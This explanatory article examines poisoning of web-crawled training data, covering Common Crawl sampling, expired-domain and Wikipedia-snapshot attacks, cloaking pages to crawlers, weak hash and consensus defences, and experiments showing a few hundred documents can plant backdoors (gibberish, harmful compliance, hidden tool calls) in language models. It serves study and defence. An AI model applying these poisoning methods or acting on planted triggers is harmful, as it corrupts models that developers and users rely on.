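# Data poisoning of web-crawled training corpora and the use of agreement between independent websites as a sign of trust

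## Web-crawled training data and the problem of trusting it

Large language models and image models learn mostly from material that software has collected from the public web. Anyone can publish there, so anyone can try to poison the data, which means placing or altering training data on purpose so that a model trained on it misbehaves. Unlike some datasets, a raw crawl of the open web has neither a person or group who could catch this nor a good early copy to compare against. In 2023 a group of security researchers suggested a substitute called the consensus rule, which is to trust an item, such as an image with its caption, only if many different websites carry it. Security agencies in four countries made this official advice in May 2025. Neither the researchers nor the agencies said how many websites are enough, or how to tell whether they are really different.

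### How a web page becomes training data

A crawler is a program that fetches a web page, collects the links on it, and fetches the pages behind those links. The best-known open collection of crawled pages comes from Common Crawl, an American non-profit that gives its copies away to researchers and companies. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its crawler also uses the sitemaps (lists of pages) that site owners publish, and it stays out of any site whose owner bars it in a file named robots.txt. No comparable mechanism screens the pages that enter the collection.

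To get text for training a language model, a developer can use the files Common Crawl releases with the markup already removed, or extract the text from the raw pages themselves. The developer then filters the pages. Common Crawl now distributes quality and topic labels from IBM's GneissWeb project alongside its data to help users pick out better pages. Such labels help filter out junk, but a well-written false page can score as high as a true one. The developer usually also removes repeated or nearly repeated items at this stage, a step called deduplication, and trains the model on what remains.

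A model that connects images with words is trained on images paired with captions. Software collects these pairs by scanning the code of each web page, recording the address of each image and taking some nearby text as its caption. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the captions in large image datasets come automatically from the page's HTML, and that nobody could check billions of examples by hand. So whoever writes a web page may also be writing the captions that a model learns from.

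Many language models depend on this supply. The Mozilla Foundation examined 47 language models in 2024 and found that 64% had used at least one filtered version of Common Crawl. Filtered Common Crawl data made up over 80% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

### What one release holds, and how pages get into it

*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical Common Crawl release. The crawler ran from 7 to 20 August and collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. At one second per page, a person would need about 68 years to look at them all. About a third of the addresses, 0.7 billion, were new to Common Crawl. The release is 360 TiB uncompressed (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Compressed, the raw pages take up 84.78 TiB and the extracted text 5.84 TiB. Common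 Crawl published a release for every month from January to November 2026, each with at least 1.97 billion pages, and the November one has 2.2 billion.

The August figures work out at roughly 65 pages per domain, but the shares are far from equal. When Allison, in *URL seeds?* (2024), asked on Common Crawl's mailing list how the crawl gets its starting addresses, the engineer Sebastian Nagel answered that it is a stratified sample. Each registered domain forms its own group, and the domain's rank by harmonic centrality determines how many pages the crawler samples from it. Harmonic centrality is a measure of how close a domain sits to all the others in the network of links. The formula, as Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives it, is

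H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), summed over every u other than v,

where d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path between the domains v and u. A domain one link away adds 1 to the score and a domain two links away adds 1/2. With three domains at one step and ten at two steps, the score is 3 + 10/2 = 8. Common Crawl considers this harder to game than PageRank, the older measure in which each page shares out its own importance among the pages it links to, and which spammers can inflate with farms of artificial links. That is worth something against spam. It does nothing about a false statement on a well-linked site, because the rank depends only on who links to whom.

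Common Crawl's sampling also affects any count of how many websites agree on something. The crawl generally stores only a random subset of a site. When Allison asked in *CC as % of the web?* (2025) what share of the open web the crawl covers, Henry S. Thompson replied "0%, to quite a few decimal places", because the web no longer has a definite size. The crawler also estimates how fast each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that hardly change (Common Crawl, 2026). A caption that appears on twenty sites might therefore be captured from only two or three of them in a given release, and an old, stable page can be missing from the release while still online. Pooling several releases would probably give a better count.

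### Poisoning and backdoors

Training on unchecked data works as well as it does partly because models tolerate random errors. A few captions that are wrong in different ways have little effect among millions of correct ones. But if someone chooses errors that all push the model in the same direction, a very small number can be enough to change what it learns.

Carlini and colleagues tested a simple poisoning attack using LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. They found 1,000 entries with the word "apple" in the caption and with images on domains that anyone could buy cheaply. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images with a single picture unrelated to apples and left the captions unchanged. They did the same for nine other words, each with its own picture, and trained a model on the result. For six of the ten words, the model classified the planted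 picture under the target word.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Suppose somebody publishes a batch of pages on which a meaningless string of letters always comes just before praise for one brand of paint. A model trained on those pages might answer ordinary questions about paint sensibly but recommend that brand whenever a question contains the string. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because testers have no reason to type the string. The poisoned apple picture needs no trigger; the model gets it wrong every time.

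### Who could vouch for the data

The form in which users receive a dataset affects how attackers can poison it and who might stop them. The curator is whoever assembles a dataset and could check what goes into it.

| Kind of dataset | What the user downloads | Example | Who could vouch for the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL-list dataset | Web addresses with captions or labels; the user then fetches each item afresh | LAION-400M | The curator, who had access to each item when making the list |
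| Snapshot dataset | A stored copy of a moderated site, taken at set times | A Wikipedia dump | The site's moderators |
| Web-crawled dataset | A stored copy of pages from across the open web | Common Crawl | Nobody |

The curator of a list of 400 million image URLs has not looked at every image and so can vouch for them only in a limited sense. The curator can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Users can then tell whether a URL still serves what it served on the day of collection or whether someone has since swapped the content (split-view poisoning). Wikipedia's moderators offer more assurance, since they read edits and undo most vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who edits just before a scheduled snapshot can have the vandalism captured before they undo it (frontrunning poisoning).

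Carlini and colleagues sort datasets into two categories. URL lists are "distributed" and stored copies are "centralized", which puts Common Crawl together with Wikipedia. That is reasonable in a study of how files reach their users, but it hides an important difference for trust, which is that Wikipedia, unlike Common Crawl, has people watching over its text. The researchers do treat Common Crawl separately when they discuss defences. The division into three comes from *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners. They call the three kinds "curated", "collected" and "web-crawled" datasets.

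### What a web crawl lacks

Both the researchers and the agencies identify the same three gaps in a web-crawled dataset. One is the lack of a trusted curator who could detect a malicious edit. Common Crawl's engineers maintain the crawler but do not moderate its content, and no staff could review two billion pages a month. Each website's owner may well check its pages, but the owner may also be the attacker.

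A web crawl also has no original version of the content to hash. The curator of a URL list can hash each item when collecting it, hopefully before any attack, so that later copies can be checked against the hash. Users of Common Crawl can hash its stored files to confirm that a download arrived intact, but this check does not detect poison that was already on a page when it was crawled.

A large change to a web page between visits is not a reliable warning sign, because there is no realistic limit on how much an honest page may change. Carlini and colleagues compared the images in LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with what the same addresses served in April 2022. By a strict measure of similarity, some 175 million images had changed, more than 40% of the dataset. They then looked at a few thousand of the domains, including the 700 with the most modified images, and found none that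 appeared malicious. Many still belonged to their original owners, and others were up for sale. A filter that treated every such change as an attack would have flagged some 175 million images in five months, nearly all of them wrongly as far as anyone can tell. The comparison covered only images, but the text around them probably changes too.

Carlini and colleagues doubt that relying on a list of trusted domains would help developers much, because they consider any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best".

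### From "could" to "should"

Carlini and colleagues briefly suggest that clients, the people who download a dataset and train on it, could rely on consensus, for example by accepting an image and its caption only when many separate websites carry the same pair. To get a false pair accepted, an attacker would have to plant it on many sites instead of just one. The researchers compare this to the problem blockchains face, where many computers with no reason to trust one another must agree on a single record.

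The researchers say that any solution based on consensus requires knowing how the training process will use the content. One developer might train on the caption alone and another on the full page. Someone also has to decide when two items count as the same after software has turned images and text into numbers, and what to do when copies conflict. The researchers leave these problems to future work. They report experiments on the attacks and measurements for hashes and better-timed snapshots, but none for consensus. Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the revised paper, said it could have discussed defences against poisoning at scale more fully.

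The May 2025 sheet makes a stronger recommendation than the 2023 paper did. Six agencies signed it: the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI from the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They rely heavily on the paper and quote its sentence about page changes. But where the researchers wrote "could", the agencies write that data consumers using web-crawled datasets "should rely on consensus-based approaches". They keep the image-caption rule as an example of what a developer "could choose" to do, and change "ad-hoc at best" to "ad-hoc and insufficient". They leave out the condition about knowing how training uses the content and the admission that the solution was still to come. The agencies cite no new test of the rule that might explain the change from "could" to "should".

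The guidance lacks a number, but the agencies do not present it as a finished method. Later in the same sheet, they concede that filtering out bad data at web scale is an active area of research and that prescribing precise methods is impractical for now. They also advise organisations not to use web-crawled data at all if they cannot do the necessary checks.

The choice of audience is odder, because the agencies write mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Only the people who assemble a corpus can apply the rule; a water company that buys a finished model has no corpus in which to count websites. A few pages later, the agencies also recommend removing duplicates and near-duplicates from training data. Developers who follow both recommendations have to count the websites before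 they deduplicate, because deduplication removes the copies that the rule requires them to count.

The agencies neither repeat nor withdraw this advice in their later joint guidance. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate, in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), referred readers to the May sheet for more on data security. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined it in issuing a revised edition on 6 March 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's summary of changes (2026) lists a new section on quarantine and testing. In the full text, hosted by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) under the same title, the agencies tell organisations to get data from trusted and reputable providers where possible, and to keep external data on isolated systems until automated tests have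 scanned it for poisoning and other malicious content. They do not mention agreement between websites, and they again refer readers to the May 2025 sheet for more on data security. The one paragraph in that sheet is therefore still the only official advice on consensus available to developers.

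## Why hashes and moderators do not protect an open web crawl

Measurements from 2022 and 2023 show that hashes on URL lists and moderators on Wikipedia let some poisoned content through or have serious drawbacks. An open crawl has no original version to compare pages against and no moderators, and improving the checks would not supply either.

### Buying the addresses on a list

A URL-list dataset stores image addresses and captions but not the images themselves. Domain names are rented, and once an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and serve whatever they like at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new owner's images under the old captions. This is the cheapest form of split-view poisoning, though an attacker could also break into a site or pressure its owner.

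Carlini and colleagues measured how far ten datasets were open to it. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which of the expired domains were for sale, and how many images $1,000 would buy. These are their figures for eight of the datasets:

| Dataset | Year of release | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 in total (at least) |
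|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets mostly have more expired domains, but new ones are not safe either. On 30 August 2022, the day COYO-700M was released, the researchers found 0.1% of its images on expired domains that cost less than $1,000. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, long enough for some of the earliest domains to lapse.

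At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of any of the ten datasets cost at most $60 a year. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images, forty times as many as the researchers replaced for each word in their apple experiment.

This matters only if people still download the lists. To find out, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived from August 2022 onwards, about 15 million a month. Some came from other internet users and general web crawlers, so the researchers counted an internet address as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's URLs they controlled, contacted all six domains, and made at least half of its requests to those domains for the dataset's URLs. For CC3M, this reduced the count from 2,401 addresses a month to 64. With this filter, they still counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they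 could have poisoned, though their server answered every image request with "not found". The true number is probably higher, because the filter misses anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses.

To check whether anyone had already carried out the attack, the researchers also looked for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. Among the CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one, which a domain squatter had bought and was using to serve an advertisement in place of every picture. The squatter presumably had no interest in AI, but anyone who trained on CC3M after the purchase may have trained on that advertisement under the original captions. The researchers found no such domain in LAION-400M, which is decent evidence that nobody was buying domains for large-scale poisoning by 2022. It is weak evidence about attackers who broke into sites without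 buying them, because the search required a change of owner.

### What a hash check costs

The standard defence is for the curator to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, usually SHA-256, next to its URL. The user's download software hashes each file it fetches and discards the file if its hash differs from the published one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second image with the same SHA-256 hash, so the check stops split-view poisoning completely if the curator fetched the image before the attack.

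A hash check also discards many harmless images, because honest site owners resize their pictures, compress them again or upload sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues had the original files from a 2018 download of CC3M and fetched the same URLs again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of what a user could still download. Only about 34,000 CC3M images were on expired domains in 2022, so the check would discard around fifty images for each one that an attacker could have replaced by buying an expired domain.

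The NSA and its partners recommend this check in their 2025 guidance. They also advise curators to fetch their own lists again periodically and remove or review anything that has changed. Removal has the same drawback as the hash check. Review is hardly possible at this scale. At one second per image, a curator of LAION-400M would need five and a half years without a break to review the 175 million images that appeared to have changed within five months.

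A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same when someone resizes or re-encodes an image, so it seems like a good compromise. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes for this reason. They do reduce false alarms. When the researchers searched CC3M for past attacks, exact hashes flagged two more suspicious domains than a looser measure of similarity did. Both were innocent, as their owners had let the registrations lapse, renewed them, and re-encoded their images.

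But a perceptual hash that is the same for an original and a resized copy has to tolerate differences, and an attacker can look for a harmful image within that tolerance. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes "would not meaningfully prevent" their attacks. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes the same weakness in NeuralHash, which relies on a neural network, and PDQ, which does not. Perceptual hashes are still useful for catching accidents, such as the squatter's advertisement, but they fail against someone who knows which hash the image has to match.

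### Who checks the hashes

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B began to publish SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an option to check these hashes to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

Users may not check the hashes that a dataset publishes. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes long before this work, but their makers supplied no official download tool, so users wrote their own. Only one of the six most popular scripts for each dataset could verify the hashes. LAION-5B's earlier hashes covered the text of the URL and caption, which stays the same when an attacker swaps the image. Three datasets that appeared after the researchers first released their paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no image hashes.

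Small datasets can be better protected. *ScatSpotter* (2024) describes a collection of dog-dropping photographs whose makers distribute it under identifiers computed from its content, so any change to the files produces a new identifier. Users can therefore check that their copy matches the curator's, but this requires the makers to distribute the images. The makers of the large URL lists chose not to do so because of storage costs, copyright and privacy.

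In May 2025, the NSA and its partners were still advising curators to attach hashes and users to check them, so adoption since 2023 appears to be partial. Someone downloading one of the six datasets may get hash checking only if they turned the option on.

### Frontrunning Wikipedia's snapshots

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site and offers snapshots instead, so an edit reaches most training sets only if it is in place when the snapshot is taken. In 2022 the English snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a fixed order, at a steady pace, over most of a day. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. A malicious edit made shortly before then only has to last until the snapshot copies it.

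The researchers made no edits to test this. They took all edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022, picked out the reversions by the words that editors use in their comments, and measured how long the preceding edit had stood. About 32% of the reverted edits had lasted more than an hour. They then estimated the share of articles for which a single well-timed edit would have ended up in the snapshot. In simplified notation, the share is

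A = (1/N) Σ bᵢ (1 − pᵢ), summed over all N articles,

where bᵢ is 1 if the edit to article i comes before the snapshot reaches it and 0 if it comes too late, and pᵢ is the probability that a moderator undoes the edit before the snapshot. Suppose that out of 100 edits only ten come in time, and that each of those has a 35% chance of being undone too soon. The expected number that get through is 10 × 0.65 = 6.5. The researchers' estimate for the real English Wikipedia was also 6.5%, though the actual mix of late edits and early reversions may be quite different from this example.

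Some assumptions in "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" make its 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia too low. Where it was unclear when the snapshot had copied an article, the paper assumes the time least favourable to the attacker, and it allows only one attempt per article. Other assumptions make the estimate too high. The paper uses the best timing, chosen with hindsight, and ignores Wikipedia's limits on how fast one person can edit and its power to block an offender's internet address. Ignoring these defences matters most, because moderators would notice if anyone vandalised a large part of Wikipedia in one day. The 6.5% is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could change. The NSA and its partners omit these conditions and write that attackers could "successfully poison as much as 6.5% of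 Wikipedia".

Many other language editions of Wikipedia look more exposed than the English one. Of the 35 that the researchers studied, 22 were easier to poison, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

### Giving moderators more time

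Carlini and colleagues propose that Wikipedia copy the articles for its snapshots in random order over a longer period. An attacker would then have to keep a bad edit live for the whole period to be sure it was copied. If moderators need a time Δ to find a bad edit and the snapshot takes a time T, this protects about 1 − Δ/T of the articles. With an average review time of 2.5 hours and a snapshot spread over 24 hours, that is roughly 90%. The calculation assumes that the attacker does not return with new accounts to repeat the edit. It also uses an average, although review times vary widely. Of the bad edits that moderators catch, they undo half within about five minutes and some only after days.

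The other proposal is to copy an article, hold the copy for a while, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that moderators undo in time from 50% to 90%, so the snapshot would contain a fifth as much vandalism. Only trusted moderators could change the held copy, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text.

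Neither proposal helps much when hardly anyone watches an article or when its language has few moderators. Both also depend on a person being able to tell that an edit is bad. The NSA and its partners give hidden watermarks as an example of a change that looks fine to a reviewer but could affect a model.

The researchers disclosed the problem to staff at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, who acknowledged it. In May 2025 the agencies still said the snapshots happened "at known times" and advised Wikipedia to randomise or delay them. This is weak evidence that Wikipedia had made neither change in the two years after the disclosure, because the agencies rely so heavily on the 2023 paper that they may have repeated its description without checking.

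Shuffling the crawl order and delaying each release both force an attacker to keep control of a page for longer than moderators need to notice. Attackers who own the website can keep control for years, with no moderator to remove the poisoned page. If Common Crawl adopted either defence, even with a six-month delay, the page would still be there.

### What a hash of a crawled page proves

Common Crawl does compute hashes. A sample record in its *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), for a page fetched on 10 July, contains a hash of the page as the crawler received it.

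Unlike a URL list, a release of stored copies gives every user the same pages, so an attacker who buys a domain later cannot change what they train on. But checking the hash cannot detect poison that was already on a page when the crawler copied it.

The hashes in a URL-list dataset have the same limit, since they only show that a file matches what the curator collected. But to get past the hashes of a new image list, an attacker must plant the poison before collection, and so has to guess which pages the curator will pick. Poisoning Common Crawl takes less knowledge because it crawls the web again every month, so an attacker who misses one release can leave the page up and wait for the next.

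A developer often cannot use an older release as the missing original, because a page may have no hash from last month to compare with this month's. Of the 2.14 billion pages in the July 2026 release, 603 million (28%) were at URLs that Common Crawl had never visited before. Many of the others may not have been in the previous release. Common Crawl (2017) reported that only about 18% of the URLs in its July 2017 release were also in the June release. The share may well be different today, but the crawler still samples pages each month rather than trying to fetch everything again.

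Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, give a simple model of this. They treat the web as an urn of URLs. In each round the crawler draws a fraction c of the urn, and then a fraction α of the URLs survives while new ones replace the rest. The share of one crawl's URLs that turn up again Δt rounds later is then

g(Δt) = c · α^Δt.

With made-up values of c = 0.5 and α = 0.9, 45% of the URLs turn up again after one round and only 27% after six. The 73% missing after six rounds consist of about 47% that have disappeared from the web and 27% that are still online but by chance were not drawn (the sum is off because of rounding). A developer cannot tell from the crawl alone whether a particular missing page has disappeared or was just not drawn.

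When Paris and colleagues tested the model on Common Crawl's releases from 2020 to 2025, one pair of values did not fit. They got a better fit by splitting the urn into a stable core, which every crawl captures, and a remainder that comes and goes. They fitted this version to domains, not individual pages, so it is only a rough guide to how much history a given page will have. Even so, it counts against using history as a check, because long records belong mainly to well-linked sites that persist. A page that an attacker put up last week has no record, but neither do a vast number of legitimate pages put up that week.

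### Why a large change is no alarm

Even when an earlier copy exists, the new one often differs from it for innocent reasons. Over five years, 12% of the images in CC3M disappeared and more than half changed in some way. In LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues found at least one changed image on 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains after five months. A check that flags almost three quarters of all domains gives a developer very little to act on.

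The LAION-400M figures probably overstate real change. The count of changed images rose only from 175 million in April 2022 to 183 million in August. If sites had kept changing at the rate of the first five months, the August figure would have been well over 200 million. LAION had not kept the original image files, so the researchers compared numerical summaries produced by an image model and counted an image as changed if the similarity fell below 0.99 out of 1. Small differences in how LAION and the researchers processed the images could account for part of the initial jump. But even if only a tenth of the changes were real, a check for changed images would have flagged about 17 million of them, with no known attack among them.

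Flagging only large changes would not solve this either. Expired domains, redesigned sites and replaced photographs all produce large changes. An attacker may need to alter only one sentence on a long page to plant a false claim, and any threshold loose enough to allow ordinary updates would allow that edit too.

The set of best-linked sites, which some developers might trust instead of relying on page history, is also unstable. In Common Crawl's *Is one vantage point enough?* (2026), a study of the million top-ranked web hosts, the engineer Thom Vaughan found that only 44% of the top 100,000 hosts in March 2026 were still in the top 100,000 in July. A developer who had based a list of trusted hosts on the March ranking would have needed to replace more than half of it four months later, or explain why the hosts that dropped out still deserved trust.

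### Different pages for different visitors

A web page may have several versions at once. A server can detect where a request comes from, and usually what kind of software sent it, and vary its response accordingly. In *Geographical location of the crawler*, a post to Common Crawl's mailing list, david r (2021) asked where the crawler runs because sites may vary their content by region.

Vaughan's study gives a rough idea of how much a host's response depends on where the request comes from. He probed the million hosts from Amsterdam, New York, San Francisco, Singapore and Santa Clara, mainly to see how many supported IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. One location would have been enough to measure the overall rate, but 5,530 hosts responded to some locations and not others. The website of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information responded to four of them and refused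 New York, probably because a firewall blocked requests from the data centre. The main site of the US telecoms regulator refused all five. A third of the hosts that published IPv6 addresses to every location gave different addresses to different locations.

The study shows that servers routinely distinguish between visitors. This is not evidence of tampering, since large sites often direct visitors to a nearby server that holds the same content. The study measured whether hosts answered and at which addresses, and did not compare what the pages contained. But an attacker could distinguish between visitors too, serving the poisoned page to the crawler and a clean one to everybody else. A developer who opened the URL in a browser to check a suspicious record would then find nothing wrong.

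Crawling from several places and comparing the results would catch some of these cases. It would also flag legitimate sites that change their language, prices or advertisements by country, and it would miss the simplest attack, in which the attacker shows every visitor the same poisoned page.

### The reviewers' objection

The IEEE reviewers who wanted Carlini and colleagues to say more about defences also complained that the attack works "only in situations where standard integrity protection measures are absent". They thought the paper neither broke an existing defence nor revealed a new kind of weakness.

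In their published reply, the researchers accept the description but dispute that it makes the attack unimportant. They write that the measures were missing from "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". They compare the situation to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers have long known how to prevent it completely, but it remains a serious problem because many still don't. The researchers also explain why dataset makers might knowingly leave the protection out. Hashes cut CC3M to a third of its size, and the makers of LAION-400M made hashes optional because, in the researchers' words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

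The researchers have the stronger argument on URL lists, although they slightly overstate how much data hash checks remove. Of the 2.2 million images that CC3M lost, 0.4 million had gone offline and would have been lost anyway. Hash checks still discard 62% of the remaining data, so many developers would reject them even if they fully understood the risk, rather than leave them out by oversight.

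The committee's objection does not apply to an open crawl, because the attack can work there even when developers run the standard checks. A developer could confirm that every file in a Common Crawl release matches its hash and still train on whatever an attacker had put on a page before the crawler copied it.

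## How much poisoned data an attacker needs

The number of websites a consensus rule should require depends on how few poisoned pages can do harm. If an attack took a million poisoned pages, having to repeat each one on two or three websites might make it impractical. If it took only a few hundred, the rule would have to require agreement among far more websites to make the attack equally difficult. Experiments suggest that planting a simple behaviour takes between 50 and about 1,000 poisoned items, and the number hardly grows with the size of the training set. There is less evidence for complicated behaviours, and for opinions on subjects that many honest pages already discuss.

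### One picture under a thousand captions

The apple experiment was part of a larger run in which Carlini and colleagues planted twenty attacks in one copy of LAION-400M, because training a separate model for each attack would have cost too much. They used the copy to train OpenCLIP, an open-source version of OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with text. Ten of the attacks targeted words, and six of those worked. The other ten tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion block a harmless picture. Each put its picture in place of 1,000 images whose captions LAION's index had marked as unsafe, and nine of them worked.

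The apple attack repeated the same picture 1,000 times under many different captions because of the way CLIP learns. CLIP turns every image and caption into a list of numbers, and training moves an image's numbers closer to its caption's. The model later labels a picture by finding the label with the closest numbers. The 1,000 captions presumably had little in common except the word "apple", so training moved the planted picture towards that word more than towards anything else.

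A thousand images out of 408 million is 0.00025% of the dataset (the paper's appendix mistakenly gives a tenth of that). Earlier attacks on this kind of model often needed 0.01%, and the attacker could also write the captions. The researchers tried no number below 1,000, so the minimum may be lower. They also trained only one model, so the success rates of 60% and 90% are each based on ten pictures.

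### From a share of the data to a number of documents

Researchers used to measure poisoned text as a share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the data for models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Three of their attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger in the prompt was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model prefer one product to another or get a simple fact wrong. The researchers then trained each model further on clean examples of helpful and harmless conversation, as companies do to turn a raw model into a chatbot. Every attack except the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect afterwards. The gibberish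 backdoor worked even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, larger models would be harder to poison, because companies train them on more text. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that poisoning 0.1% is still practical because an attacker could change 6.5% of Wikipedia, but their estimate doesn't account for the moderators who would notice vandalism on that scale. Their experiment also could not show whether the share of poisoned tokens mattered or the number, because they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always one million tokens.

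Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on between 6 and 260 billion tokens. The standard amount was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models saw far more clean text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

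The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The minimum number needed for this behaviour is therefore between 100 and 250.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model trained on its standard amount of data. If attacks required a fixed share of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to have the same effect on the largest model as 250 had on the smallest. The results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with these findings when their percentages are converted to tokens. Their gibberish attack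 was clearly effective from one million tokens, and the next smaller amount they tested was 100,000. The minimum that Souly and colleagues found, between roughly 170,000 and 420,000 tokens, falls within that range, although the two groups measured success differently.

Adding clean documents does not dilute this kind of attack because the trigger never appears in them, so every example of what follows the trigger is still a poisoned one. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

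The researchers also tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German, by taking an existing model, Pythia, from halfway through its training and continuing from there. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed somewhat more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If so, an attacker whose pages end up scattered through a corpus would get those updates without having to arrange the spacing.

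A constant number makes poisoning harder to filter out. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and a filter removes 90% of them, the 250 that remain could be enough. In the August 2026 Common Crawl release, 250 pages would be about one page in 8.6 million.

### How constant the number is

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers rarely use raw web pages for this, but fine-tuning experiments take little enough compute to repeat many times, so they give a better idea of how the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs varies.

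Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. They fitted a formula to the results:

S = 0.86 · n^(−(0.86^β)),

where S is the success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data costs the attacker three more examples. The researchers warn that small changes to the data would produce a different formula, so it would be unwise to apply this one to much larger datasets.

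The number depends much more on the behaviour and the training recipe. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) and *SilentCall* (2026) describe other fine-tuning experiments, and the minimum differs by a factor of about twenty:

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Size of the dataset | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Llama models comply with harmful requests | 1,000 to 10,000 in total | About 50 |
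| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo answers in German | 1,000 to 100,000 in total | 50 to 90 |
| *Homeopathic Learning* | Qwen3-8B answers a user called Michael in German | 100,000 clean examples | Between 400 and 500 |
| *SilentCall* | Qwen3-4B secretly calls a software tool | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | About 1,000, and never fewer than 750 |

Even for the same model and behaviour, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate (which sets the size of each update) by a factor of 16, the number needed rose from 20 to 90.

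*SilentCall* reports 161 training runs, and none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when poison made up almost half of the data. This is good evidence that a large share of poison does not make up for a small number of poisoned examples. The runs are weaker evidence about whether adding clean data dilutes the poison's effect, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

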